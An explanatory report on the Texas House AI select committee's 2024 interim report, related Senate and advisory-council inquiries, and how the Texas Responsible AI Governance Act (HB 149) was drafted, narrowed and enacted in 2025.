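# The Texas House AI committee's interim report to the 89th Legislature and the bills that followed

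## The committee and the other Texas inquiries into AI in 2024

The House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies was a temporary five-member committee of the Texas House of Representatives. House Speaker Dade Phelan created it on April 2, 2024, to study artificial intelligence (AI) before the Legislature's next regular session. Six weeks later the committee sent the House a fifty-page report on its first hearing. In 2025 the Legislature passed several laws on AI. The broadest was House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, by the committee's chair, Giovanni Capriglione. At least three other inquiries into AI were under way in Texas in 2024, and Capriglione led or co-led two of them, so the committee's report did not necessarily lead to the laws.

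The Texas Legislature meets in regular session every two years, for at most 140 days. The 88th Legislature met in 2023, and the 89th from January 14 to June 2, 2025. Members start filing bills in the November before a session. They filed more than 1,200 on a single Monday in November 2026 (Ardary, 2026, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*). Between sessions, a period known as the interim, committees study subjects that the Speaker assigns in the House and the lieutenant governor assigns in the Senate. In a resolution on joint committees, the Legislature explained that committees do this work because some issues remain unresolved when a session ends and others emerge afterwards. A committee usually ends its study with an interim report, which can recommend a law but is not binding. A member still has to file a bill and get it through both chambers.

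### The select committee and its deadline

A select committee exists for one subject and a limited time. Phelan's charge to this one, as set out in the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024), had four parts:

1. examine the current state of AI and emerging technologies and how public and private actors use them;
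2. determine their effect on sectors of society, including employment, healthcare, homeland and national security, and transportation;
3. identify what policy has to consider if public and private actors in Texas are to deploy them responsibly;
4. formulate recommendations for legislative, policy, regulatory and remedial action.

NE Newsroom's *Walle appointed to important A.I. Select Committee* (2024) reprints Speaker Phelan's announcement, in which he said that AI could change the world but that lawmakers first had to consider the consequences of its uses. He singled out data privacy and cybersecurity. Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, chaired the committee. According to the policy group Texas Policy Research, the other members were Republicans Jeff Leach of Allen and Angelia Orr of Itasca and Democrats Oscar Longoria of Mission and Armando Walle of Houston.

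Phelan wanted an initial report by May 16, 2024, which gave the committee 44 days. It heard twelve witnesses on April 29, from 10:05 a.m. to 3:26 p.m. according to its minutes. That left 17 days to write the report. The members' covering letter is dated May 16, and Phelan issued a statement on the report the same day. In the report, the committee summarized the testimony and passed on the witnesses' recommendations without endorsing them.

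*Initial Interim Report of the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Baker Botts, puts the committee's creation in 2023, which is a year too early. The firm may have confused the committee with the AI Advisory Council, which dates from a 2023 law. The title of the House committee's report names the 89th Legislature, which did not convene until January 2025. A Senate committee gave almost the same title to a report of December 20, 2024, that also deals with AI, so someone looking for the House report can easily find the Senate's instead.

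### The October hearing and the question of a second report

The National Law Review noted when Phelan created the committee that it could submit additional reports as needed, and the members wrote in May that they intended to continue in "subsequent hearings and reports". Phelan's proclamation for a select committee on schools, *Creation of House Select Committee on Educational Opportunity and Enrichment* (2023), also allowed further reports. It gave the members the powers of a standing committee and set the committee to expire on the day the 89th Legislature convened. If he used the same terms for the AI committee, it ceased to exist on January 14, 2025.

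The select committee held a second hearing on October 1, 2024. The minutes show Capriglione, Leach and Orr present, and do not show either of the two Democrats arriving. The members heard invited testimony on five subjects: AI in unlicensed industries, licensed industries, transportation and healthcare, and the recommendations the committee should make.

The select committee's *Witness List* (2024) for the day has 23 names. The members heard about healthcare from the Texas Medical Association, the Texas Hospital Association, the Texas Association of Health Plans and two people from the University of Texas's medical institutions. The witnesses on licensed industries included the State Securities Board, the Texas Bankers Association and the Texas Association of Broadcasters. Those on unlicensed industries included the consulting firm Accenture and X Corp., the owner of the social network X.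 The Texas Department of Transportation sent a witness on transportation. Only two witnesses were listed for recommendations, the subject closest to legislation: Ben Bhatti of the Texas AI Association and Zach Whiting of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. The list includes no consumer or civil-liberties organization, though three appear on the select committee's *Witness List* (2024) for April: Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF-Austin.

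In its two hearings, the committee covered three of the four sectors in its charge. Employment, the first of the four, never had its own agenda item.

No report on the October hearing has been found. Web searches under the committee's name return only the May 2024 report. A stored copy of the Texas House of Representatives' *Committee Interim Reports Archives* doesn't settle whether another exists, because it lists no titles under the 88th Legislature's select committees, not even the May 2024 report. Unless a second report exists, the committee made no recommendations under its own name and fulfilled the fourth part of its charge only by relaying what witnesses had asked for.

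### Capriglione's stakeholder group

Capriglione had started work on a bill before the committee existed. On January 22, 2024, he issued a request for information on how Texas should regulate AI, with replies due by March 15. He received 47 replies from businesses, trade associations, consumer groups, non-profits and academics. On May 14, two days before the committee reported, he presented the results and an outline of a bill to stakeholders. His slides, *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (2024), listed five efforts: the stakeholder group, the AI Advisory Council, the select committee, the Senate Business and Commerce Committee's study and the Legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus. He planned to circulate a first draft in the summer and a second in the fall, and to file the bill in November.

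The report was published on May 16, so it cannot be the source of anything already in the May 14 outline. That material could have come from the April 29 hearing, which Capriglione chaired, or from the 47 replies, which were due before Phelan created the committee.

Capriglione also told the meeting that his outline did not apply to government. According to his slides, rules for government would come from the AI Advisory Council.

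### The AI Advisory Council

The Legislature set up this council in 2023 through House Bill 2060, which Capriglione wrote and Senator Tan Parker sponsored in the Senate. It was to study and monitor the AI systems that state agencies develop, buy or use. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060* (2023), in the version a Senate committee approved in May, provided for seven members: one from each chamber, the head of the Department of Information Resources (DIR, the state's technology agency) and four people the governor would appoint for their expertise in ethics, AI, police use of AI, and constitutional rights. Capriglione and Parker became co-chairs. DeShong reported in *Capriglione and Parker to Co-Chair AI Advisory Council* that the governor chose the chief information officer of the Texas A&M University System, the director of a computing institute at Rice University, a cybersecurity executive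 and a former U.S. attorney.

The council's raw material was a set of inventories. By July 1, 2024, every agency in the executive and legislative branches had to list each automated decision system that it was developing, using or buying, a term that covers any algorithm that makes or supports a government decision. For each system the agency had to give:

- the vendor, the purpose and the kinds of data that go in;
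- whether the system decides by itself or only informs an official;
- whether an independent third party had tested it, and whether it had a known bias;
- what it cost to acquire and run.

Texas 2036's *The AI Advisory Council*, a policy organization's guide to the law, picked out the question about independent testing as notable.

The council began work months after the bill's deadlines, which were October 1, 2023, for appointments and November 1 for a first meeting. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers and agency leaders experiment, ponder policies for an AI future* (2024), published on March 26, dates the appointments to February and reports that the council had been meeting for less than a month. In March, May and June, the council heard from eleven agencies, including the departments of transportation, public safety and criminal justice, the attorney general's office and the Texas Education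 Agency, as DeShong noted in *State Agencies Due to Submit AI Inventories*.

The final text of the law required the council to report to the Legislature by December 1, 2024. The council had to summarize what it had found in the inventories and assess how the state's use of AI affects residents' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy. It also had to recommend policies against unfair discrimination and advise on whether the state needed a code of ethics for AI. The law abolished the council on January 1, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Terminated Act relating to the creation of the artificial intelligence advisory council*.

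The council's conclusions are not known, because four web searches and a news search found no copy of its report. The Senate Business and Commerce Committee's instructions included monitoring the council's findings. The committee's report of December 20, nearly three weeks after the council's deadline, described the council's task but cited no report from it. The council may have reported too late for the senators to use its findings, the senators may have had the report and left it out, or the council may never have issued one. Capriglione's statement that rules for government would come from the council is therefore evidence only of a plan.

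The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, created by House Bill 149, is a separate, later body with a confusingly similar name. The provisions creating it entered the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* on January 1, 2026, and its remit extends beyond state agencies.

### The Senate committee's report of December 2024

The Senate began its own study nine days after Phelan's proclamation, when Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick issued his *2024 Interim Legislative Charges* on April 11, 2024. He told the Business and Commerce Committee to recommend "a responsible regulatory framework for AI development" and to propose legal changes that would prevent the use of AI to exploit the work of the state's broadcasters, musicians and filmmakers without permission. He gave the Criminal Justice Committee a charge on predators who use AI and deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video of people)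 to exploit children, and the Higher Education Committee a charge on AI in teaching and on the ethics and ownership of AI that universities develop.

The Business and Commerce Committee took testimony on AI on August 27, at a hearing that also covered a state fund for power plants. The Texas Workforce Commission described a chatbot that answers questions about unemployment benefits. The Department of Insurance told the senators that 70 percent of insurers were actively exploring AI in homeowners' insurance, and members warned against models that might discriminate unfairly in price or coverage. At least two witnesses testified in both chambers' inquiries that year. Drew Hamilton of the Texas A&M Cybersecurity Center had testified to the House committee in April, and Ezequiel Silva of the Texas Medical Association did so in October.

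AI takes up four pages of the Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce's *Interim Report to the 89th Legislature* (2024), between insurance costs and non-compete agreements. The senators, unlike the House committee, made recommendations in their own name. They called for comprehensive model legislation and proposed seven steps toward it:

1. Create an ethical code of conduct for state agencies' use of AI, and direct DIR to set standards for certifying the AI systems that agencies contract for.
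2. Direct each agency to publish a report every two years on the AI systems it deploys, including their data inputs and decision-making processes.
3. Require deployers, the people or firms that put AI to use, to disclose when and how they use it.
4. Require bias audits of all AI algorithms in critical sectors such as healthcare, financial services, employment and insurance, possibly with public results.
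5. Ensure that people whom an AI-driven decision affects can appeal it and ask for a human review.
6. Define the roles of developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, so as to separate their liability when a system causes harm.
7. Strengthen protections for people in radio, television, music and film against unauthorized commercial use of their identities.

The first two cover subjects that House Bill 2060 had assigned to the AI Advisory Council and that Senate Bill 1964 addressed in 2025. They would also have made the council's work permanent. Agencies prepared the July 2024 inventories as a one-time exercise and sent them to DIR, the council and legislative committees, with no duty to publish them.

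Several of the others were familiar by December. Capriglione's May 14 outline already included notice to consumers, an explanation of the decision or an appeal to a human, and separate duties for developers and deployers. Such a provision in a 2025 bill is therefore weak evidence that its drafter was following the Senate. Bias audits are more distinctive. Capriglione had proposed that deployers carry out impact assessments, and he reported that respondents to his request disagreed about whether validation should be done internally or by a third party.

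The last recommendation addresses Patrick's instruction about the entertainment industries. Music representatives had asked the senators to protect an artist's name, image, likeness and voice. The committee described the existing Texas right of publicity as a protection against unauthorized commercial use of a deceased person's identity, which is of little help to a living singer whose voice someone has cloned.

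## What the May 2024 report says and how it was written

Most of the report summarizes the testimony of the twelve witnesses, with a list of recommendations after each summary. The committee grouped the witnesses under six subjects: background on AI, homeland and national security, elections, the dangers of AI, cybersecurity, and the views of industry and advocacy groups. Of the 73 recommendations, eleven are listed under Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, and one under Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. A language model produced the first draft, so confirming a witness's exact words requires checking another record.

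### How the committee used AI

The Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies described the process in a disclaimer near the front:

1. The committee extracted the audio from the posted video of the five-and-a-half-hour hearing.
2. A machine-learning service converted the audio to text, with a timestamp and a confidence score for each word and punctuation mark.
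3. The committee split the text into segments and ran them through a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model summarized the testimony, drew up a table of contents and helped with research and with organizing written testimony.
4. Further queries to the model picked out the most striking quotations and the main recommendations.
5. People did much of the research, and edited and proofread the text.

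An editor could have used the confidence scores to find words the transcription service might have gotten wrong. The committee did not say whether anyone did.

In Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers turn to AI to write report on AI*, Capriglione said he used ChatGPT and other tools partly to show what they could do and partly because the deadline was short. The first draft was "a little clunky", and some passages lacked context. The committee's clerk spent days editing it, with much of that time going to checking that the model had captured quotations and recommendations correctly. Capriglione still thought AI had made the report more thorough, because the model had processed the whole hearing and "never got tired". AI also wrote the first version of the disclaimer.

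Some machine-written text in the report seems to have come from the hearing, which Capriglione opened with cloned voices of the five members reading remarks from an AI script-writing tool. KENS 5's *Texas lawmakers studying the impact of artificial intelligence hold first hearing* quotes a sentence from his cloned voice about AI transforming the world. The same sentence, with one word different, opens the report's chapter on the background of AI. The committee did not mark it as part of the demonstration.

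### Two faulty passages

Lucas Hansen, co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates what AI can do, testified about AI's dangers. The summary of his testimony first uses "the bitter lesson" to mean a "collapse of AI" that results from how easily people can reproduce and use the technology. The phrase comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who meant something else by it. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that AI researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later holds them back, and that general methods that exploit more computing power, namely search and learning, eventually win. The lesson is bitter for the researchers whose favored approach lost, as happened in Sutton's examples of chess, Go and speech recognition.

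The committee reproduced Sutton's explanation almost word for word, citing the essay in an endnote but without using quotation marks or naming him. The next few sentences apply the phrase to AI taking over the work of artists, lawyers, teachers and translators, which is not Sutton's subject. Hansen may have made a connection that the summary left out, for instance that one general-purpose system can now do part of many different jobs.

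The other passage concerns Drew Hamilton, director of the Texas A&M Cybersecurity Center, who asked ChatGPT about the intersection of AI and cybersecurity and kept getting answers about climate change. The summary presents this as an example of "poisoned" data. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts false or malicious material into a model's training data or alters what is already there. The committee explained this correctly further down the same page. An off-topic answer is not evidence of such an attack, because a chatbot can misinterpret a question even if nobody has tampered with its training data. The only cause the summary suggests is that the model might have learned from weather forecasts, which would not be poisoning either.

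Readers cannot tell from the text alone what caused these faults. The witnesses, Hansen and Hamilton, may have used the terms loosely, the model may have joined separate remarks, or an editor may have added a wrong explanation. Comparing the text with the video could settle the question.

Two other summaries in the report match independent records. A reporter's account of the hearing includes the same main proposals from Andrew Cates, a lawyer who testified on elections. Scherer's one recommendation, that people should receive notice and an explanation when AI affects a decision about them, matches his earlier testimony in Washington State. *Washingtonians Deserve Better Than HB 1951* (Scherer, 2024) criticized a bill there for giving workers and consumers neither notice nor an explanation. The report's faults are therefore a reason to be careful with its technical explanations, but not to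 dismiss the whole report.

### Two definitions of AI and twelve risks

The committee compared two definitions of AI without choosing between them. The first was then in Texas law, in the 2023 act that set up the AI Advisory Council, and came from a European Union expert group's work of 2019. As the Texas Legislature enacted it, an AI system must be capable of two things:

- perceiving an environment by acquiring and processing data, and interpreting the results so as to act or to imitate intelligent behavior, "given a specific goal";
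- learning and adapting its behavior by analyzing how its earlier actions affected the environment.

The committee miscopied the first part as "given by a specific goal".

The second definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It covers any machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Its examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The OECD adds that systems differ in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after deployment.

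The difference affects which systems a law covers. A chatbot that does not change after its release clearly counts as AI under the OECD's wording, but it might not meet the second part of the Texas definition because it does not learn from the effects of its own answers. The committee noted that newer state laws tended to use the OECD's version, and House Bill 149 later followed it closely. The Texas definition expired with the advisory council.

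On the management of risk, the committee reprinted a list from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. The list comes from a draft profile on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. The twelve risks are:

1. easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
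2. confabulation, or false content that a model states with confidence;
3. dangerous or violent recommendations;
4. leaks of personal data;
5. environmental damage from the resources that training consumes;
6. poor arrangements between people and AI, such as over-reliance or emotional entanglement;
7. misinformation and content that nobody has vetted;
8. easier cyberattacks, and attacks on the models themselves;
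9. infringement of intellectual property;
10. obscene or abusive content, including sexual images of children;
11. toxicity, bias and uniformity in what models produce;
12. components from outside suppliers that nobody can trace or has checked properly.

The committee did not rank the risks or match them to possible laws. The list also covers less than the hearing did. Hiring was one of the main concerns of the consumer and worker advocates, but an algorithm that scores job applicants may fall outside the list because it need not generate any content.

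### Training data, the military and the police

Matthew Lease, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, gave the introduction to AI. He distinguished systems by how much they leave to people. A weather forecast only gives people information, a shopping recommendation steers their choices, and a spam filter makes the decision itself. He wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data so that users could judge whether to rely on the results. He also wanted a person to review AI output in critical decisions, because models pick up the biases of the data they learn from and because even their creators understand them less as they grow more complex. He also asked for diverse data and development teams, training for workers, and a comprehensive regulatory framework.

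Lieutenant General Richard Coffman of Army Futures Command also argued that a human should make or review the final decision when the Army uses AI to identify targets and assess collateral damage. The committee added the Defense Department's five principles for ethical AI, which call for systems that are responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A state legislature does not set the Army's rules, so little of this could become Texas law. The legislature could do more with Coffman's requests for state privacy policies, partnerships with universities, public education and accountability for people who misuse AI.

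Lieutenant Steven Stone of the Texas Department of Public Safety pointed to a gap in the criminal law. In 2023 the Texas Legislature had extended the child pornography statute to images made with AI, but only if the child was recognizable as an actual person and someone had used an image of that child to make the material. AI can now generate a realistic picture of a child who does not exist, and Stone testified that the police could not file a charge over such a picture. He argued that the charge should depend on what the image shows and should not require identifying a victim.

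The committee supported his argument with figures from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which received 4,700 reports in 2023 of child sexual abuse material or other exploitative content linked to generative AI. The committee also described the prosecutions of a psychiatrist in North Carolina and a registered sex offender in Pittsburgh. Both men had altered pictures of real children or possessed altered ones, so neither prosecution illustrates the gap that Stone described.

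The summary also records Stone's complaint that the law covered videos but not still images. This fits the offense in Senate Bill 1361 rather than the child pornography statute, which applies to "visual material", a wider term. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, Senate Bill 1361 made it a crime to produce or distribute a sexually explicit deepfake video of a person without consent. Stone also asked for tools that help the police tell AI-made images from real ones, public warnings about scams that use cloned voices, and limits on police systems that make decisions without human oversight.

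### Elections

Texas already had a law on election deepfakes. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) made it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and cause it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The act defined such a video as one made to deceive that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. The offense was a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $4,000. The committee described the act as a regulation of AI-generated content, but the act does not mention AI and would also have covered a video faked by hand.

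Cates wanted the offense to cover photos, sound and text as well as video, and at the hearing raised a recent mailing against Speaker Phelan. The political group Club for Growth Action had sent voters a doctored picture of Phelan hugging Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the U.S. House (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The mailing fell outside the 2019 law both because it contained no video and because it went out just before the 30-day period began. Capriglione replied to Cates that a video is only "multiple images played really quickly" and that the law might need an update. The committee left the exchange out of its report.

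Cates also proposed making the offense a third-degree felony, which carries two to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. He reasoned that political groups fear felonies and may not know about misdemeanors. He accepted that such a law would raise First Amendment questions and would have to allow parody, but he thought the state's interest in protecting elections was strong enough to justify it. The legal ground was uncertain because a Texas appeals court had held another part of the same section of the Election Code unconstitutional in 2023, and a higher court had agreed to review the ruling, according to TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024).

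Cates also asked whether laws that apply to "a person" who produces political advertising would cover AI output if it has no human author under copyright law. The worry seems overstated, because copyright decides who owns a work, and someone who orders an advertisement and mails it to voters has still acted even if no human counts as its author.

Persily was less sure how much deepfakes matter. He told the members that they make up little of what an average user sees, and that people were getting better at spotting false information but worse at recognizing true information. Politicians can exploit this by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. He also demonstrated Civox, a system that phones voters and converses with them. Despite his doubts about deepfakes, his list includes a ban on them in candidates' advertising, along with labels on AI-made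 political content, audits of models for political and racial bias, and curbs on chatbots that answer important questions about elections. His testimony supports labels and public education more than a ban, because a loud campaign against deepfakes could deepen the distrust that worried him.

Samuel Derheimer of Hart InterCivic, a voting-machine manufacturer in Austin, considered false information about how elections work the main threat. He testified that the voting systems used in Texas contain no AI, cannot connect to the internet and reject unauthorized software. His three recommendations closely follow federal guidance for election officials: defend against phishing, limit opportunities for impersonation, and plan for more fake content than an office can answer.

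### Scams and cybersecurity

Hansen compared cybercriminals to small businesses. AI lowers their costs, so there will be more scams. He demonstrated this live by using Capriglione's LinkedIn page to write a personalized phishing email, and he showed that one photograph or a YouTube video is enough to fake a person's picture or voice. It follows from his comparison that a measure can be worthwhile even if criminals can get around it. Removing a watermark, for example, takes time and money.

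He asked for a law against deepfakes made without the subject's consent, stricter liability, and labels on AI-made content on all social media platforms. He preferred civil suits to criminal penalties, which he thought might be too severe, and he warned that malicious intent could be hard to prove. The 2019 election law depended on proof of intent, and Cates's proposals would have raised the penalty without removing that difficulty. Hansen also thought liability rules or insurance could help make AI companies more careful. A company that slows down to add safeguards can lose customers to a faster rival, and he believed many companies would welcome rules that bound all of them.

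Hamilton's main concern was data integrity. Texas A&M uses AI in farming, where corrupted data about soil or weather could lead to bad decisions, and he saw the same danger in power grids and refineries. He recommended continuous checks on data sources, limits on the resale of consumer data and more government oversight of its collection. He also suggested that AI could defend networks by spotting anomalies or constantly changing a firewall's settings.

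### How far Texas should regulate

Industry and consumer advocates disagreed most sharply. Renzo Soto, representing TechNet, an association of technology executives, wanted legal restrictions only on specific high-risk uses. He argued that broader restrictions would stifle innovation and that existing law could already deal with many malicious actors. He preferred a federal framework to separate state rules, but wanted the states' laws to be compatible until Congress passed one. He also urged legislators to follow NIST's work and to consider market solutions for detecting deepfakes.

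A member asked Soto who should be liable when AI causes harm. According to the committee's summary, he proposed defining high-risk uses and testing and independently auditing the systems. Those steps might prevent some harm, but they don't establish who is liable for the rest.

Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, which tests products for consumers, doubted that companies would submit to scrutiny. Facebook and Uber, he testified, had manipulated their systems to evade it. AI products are also hard to test because the same test can give different results each time. As an example of accidental bias he cited Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm, which had favored people with lighter skin. He asked for:

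- disclosure when a consumer is dealing with AI or when AI makes a decision about them;
- routine audits for bias, possibly with public results;
- a right to opt out of AI-driven decisions and to appeal them, on the model of credit-reporting law;
- an extension of the law on deceptive practices to companies that deceive testers and regulators;
- privacy rules under which companies collect only the data they need.

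Brookman did not want Texas to wait for Congress, since states had historically moved faster on technology and privacy.

Scherer focused on decisions about jobs, mortgages, apartments and college places. He argued that people should know when an AI system is in use, what it measures and how it reaches a decision, and that anyone it turns down should get an explanation. He did not ask for audits or a right of appeal, according to the summary. An explanation would help a rejected applicant find a mistake, but without the right of appeal Brookman wanted, the explanation would not oblige anyone to correct the mistake.

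The two sides agreed on more than their general positions suggest. Soto and Brookman both wanted chatbots to identify themselves, and both supported independent audits. Brookman wanted audits especially for systems that make significant decisions, which overlap with Soto's high-risk uses. They disagreed about whether companies should have to publish the audit results, whether individuals should gain new rights, and whether Texas should act alone. Brookman's examples make a reasonable case against relying on companies to audit themselves. The summary contains no comparable evidence for Soto's claim that broad rules would stifle innovation, although conflicting state laws would clearly raise companies' costs.

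Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin, warned against hasty laws, especially criminal penalties for deepfakes, which could also apply to parody or impersonation. He disagreed with Cates over felony penalties, though both wanted to protect parody. Welch also criticized monopolistic technology companies and opaque systems that influence rents and hiring, and called for stronger legal protection against those harms. He wanted legislators to deal with present harms before speculative ones.

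### What the committee endorsed

The committee wrote at the start of the report that including a recommendation "does not signify endorsement". In the conclusion, it wrote that the full House should seriously consider "many of these initial recommendations" while working on a statewide AI framework and a series of single-subject bills. The committee never said which recommendations it meant. It could not have meant all of them, because the House could not follow both Cates's recommendation on felonies and Hansen's on civil remedies.

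Persily proposed the ban on deepfakes in political advertising that Texas Policy Research listed among the report's "legislative recommendations". The committee itself committed only to the plan for one broad law and several narrow ones.

None of the 73 items concerns how state agencies should choose or buy AI systems. Stone asked for better tools for the police but not for rules on buying them. The Senate committee took up that subject in its December report.

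## From the first draft to the Texas AI law, October 2024 to December 2026

The select committee had urged the House to consider a statewide AI framework. That framework began as a set of duties on private companies, but by the time it became law in June 2025, it was mainly a list of banned purposes. Capriglione circulated a draft in the fall of 2024, filed a revised version as House Bill 1709 on December 23, and filed a much shorter replacement, House Bill 149, on March 14, 2025. The filing dates come from *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) by TCAI, an advocacy group that followed the bill. All three versions are called TRAIGA, after the initials of the act's title.

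### Duties on developers and deployers

Capriglione's draft, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, was built around high-risk systems, meaning AI systems that make or contribute to a consequential decision. Such decisions had a material effect on a person's access to things like jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. Small businesses were exempt. Everyone else who handled a high-risk system had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, and each group had further duties:

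- Developers had to give deployers a written report on the system's proper uses, known limits, training data and risks.
- Distributors, who sell systems that others have built, had to withdraw any system they knew broke the rules.
- Deployers had to assess the system's impact twice a year, assign trained people to oversee its decisions, and tell consumers which factors it would use.

The draft also would have banned some uses, including social scoring (rating people by their behavior or personal traits) and reading people's emotions without their consent. The attorney general would have enforced the act, and consumers could have sued over banned uses, but only for a court order and legal fees.

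Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, filed as House Bill 1709, kept this structure but covered fewer systems. A system was high-risk only if its output weighed more heavily in the decision than any other factor. A credit model would not have qualified if the bank gave equal weight to a loan officer's judgment. The bill made impact assessments annual and removed the duty to assign human overseers, the ban on emotion recognition and the consumer's right to sue. It also raised the fines. A company that failed to correct an ordinary violation would have paid up to $100,000, compared with $10,000 in the draft.

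### Bans that depend on intent

In March, Capriglione dropped the high-risk category, along with its developers' reports, impact assessments and risk-management policies. His first version of House Bill 149 required only government agencies to tell people when they were dealing with AI. The limits on social scoring and biometric identification now applied only to government as well.

For private companies, House Bill 149 replaced the duties in House Bill 1709 with bans that depend on the developer's or deployer's intent. House Bill 1709 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination. House Bill 149 banned developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". A disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one protected group, was not enough to prove that intent.

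The change was partly justified, because House Bill 1709 would have banned any system "capable of producing" illegal sexual images, which could have outlawed many general-purpose image generators. House Bill 149 banned only systems made with the "sole intent" of producing such material, but that is too narrow, because a developer can point to any lawful use as a second purpose. Hansen had warned the select committee in 2024 that malicious intent could be hard to prove.

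The main versions compare as follows:

| | Fall 2024 draft | House Bill 1709 | House Bill 149 as filed | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules for private companies | Bans, reports, impact assessments twice a year, human oversight, disclosure | Bans, reports, yearly impact assessments, disclosure | Bans | Bans, disclosure in health care |
| Consumers' own rights | Lawsuit over banned uses, appeal, explanation | Appeal, explanation | Appeal, explanation | None |
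| Time to correct a violation | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Fine for a banned use that a company could have corrected but did not | $40,000–$100,000 | $80,000–$200,000 | $10,000–$12,000 | $10,000–$12,000 |
| Fine for a violation that nobody can correct | $40,000–$100,000 | $80,000–$200,000 | $80,000–$200,000 | $80,000–$200,000 |
| Further fine per day | $1,000–$20,000 | $2,000–$40,000 | $2,000–$40,000 | $2,000–$40,000 |
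| AI council | 8 members, could make rules | 10 members, could make rules | 10 members, no binding rules | 7 members, no binding rules |

### Changes in the House and Senate

The House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency heard the bill on March 26 and adopted a substitute on April 2, with a recorded vote of 13–0 (Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, 2025). According to the Texas Legislature's analysis, the substitute removed the right to appeal an AI decision and have it explained. It also barred private lawsuits under the act and left enforcement solely to the attorney general, apart from sanctions by licensing agencies. It exempted insurers from the new discrimination ban if they were already subject to other rules on unfair discrimination.

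The House substitute by Capriglione (2025) still banned using AI to restrict people for their political views, including on social media. A floor amendment replaced that section with a ban on AI whose "sole intent" is to infringe constitutional rights. The House then passed the bill 146–3 on April 23.

The bill went to the Senate Business and Commerce Committee, which had published its own AI recommendations in December. The Senate substitute to Capriglione's bill (2025) treated federally insured banks as complying with the discrimination ban if they followed banking law. It also required health-care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. The committee approved the substitute 11–0.

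The Senate adopted three amendments by the bill's Senate sponsor, Charles Schwertner, on May 23, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Unlike the committee's text, the final text excludes public universities and hospital districts from the definition of "governmental entity", so the act's limits on government social scoring and biometric identification don't apply to them.

The Texas Senate passed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* 31–0 on May 23, 2025, and the House voted 121–17 on May 30 to accept the Senate's changes. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22.

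### Why the bill shrank

House Bill 1709 met "aggressive pushback from the tech industry and free-market groups", according to TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). The timing suggests that the pushback led Capriglione to narrow the bill. TCAI overstated how much he narrowed it when it described the new version as largely limited to government systems, since provisions such as the bans on discrimination and on encouraging self-harm also apply to private companies.

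The witness list for March 26 shows that little organized opposition to the bill remained. The Texas Public Policy Foundation and Cicero Action supported it, and only Americans for Prosperity testified against it. Soto of TechNet and the head of the Texas Association of Business testified without taking a side, as did the Insurance Council of Texas, a week before the substitute gave insurers their exemption. No consumer or civil-rights organization is on the list, so none testified that day for the rights to an appeal and an explanation, which the committee removed a week later.

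NY1 (2025) reported critics' fears that the bill would weaken Texas in competition with China, and Capriglione's reply that he had tried to balance innovation against serious risks. Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) reported that supporters saw a first step against racial profiling, loss of privacy and opaque government decisions, while critics expected less innovation and more legal uncertainty. Both of these objections applied more strongly to House Bill 1709, which would have required companies to produce regular assessments and judge which of their systems were high-risk.

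Texas Policy Research still opposed the shorter bill. Its *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* recalls that the group urged a no vote unless legislators substantially amended the bill, arguing that it would expand the regulatory state, cost taxpayers money and create barriers to innovation. The group's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* describes the new AI council as a state oversight body, but the final act gives the council no power to make binding rules. The act also limits the cost to taxpayers by letting a state agency leave a new duty undone in any fiscal year for which the Legislature has not specifically provided the money. The objection about barriers is weaker, since most companies have no paperwork to file and break the law only if they act with a prohibited intent.

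Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin welcomed the bill, telling the Texas Tribune that it "focuses on real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios". He had asked the select committee for that focus, but also for protection against opaque systems that influence rents and hiring. The act does little about those systems unless someone intends to discriminate.

Consumer advocates have a stronger objection, which is that bias in AI is often accidental. The enacted ban would not cover cases like the photo-cropping algorithm that Brookman had described to the select committee. After the final House vote, Capriglione called the law the nation's most robust "outcomes-based" framework, Pluribus News reported. The label doesn't fit the discrimination ban, because a discriminatory outcome alone does not violate it.

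### A rejected job applicant

If a large company used an AI tool to score résumés and the tool rejected an applicant before anyone read her file, Scherer wanted the applicant to receive notice of the tool and an explanation of the decision.

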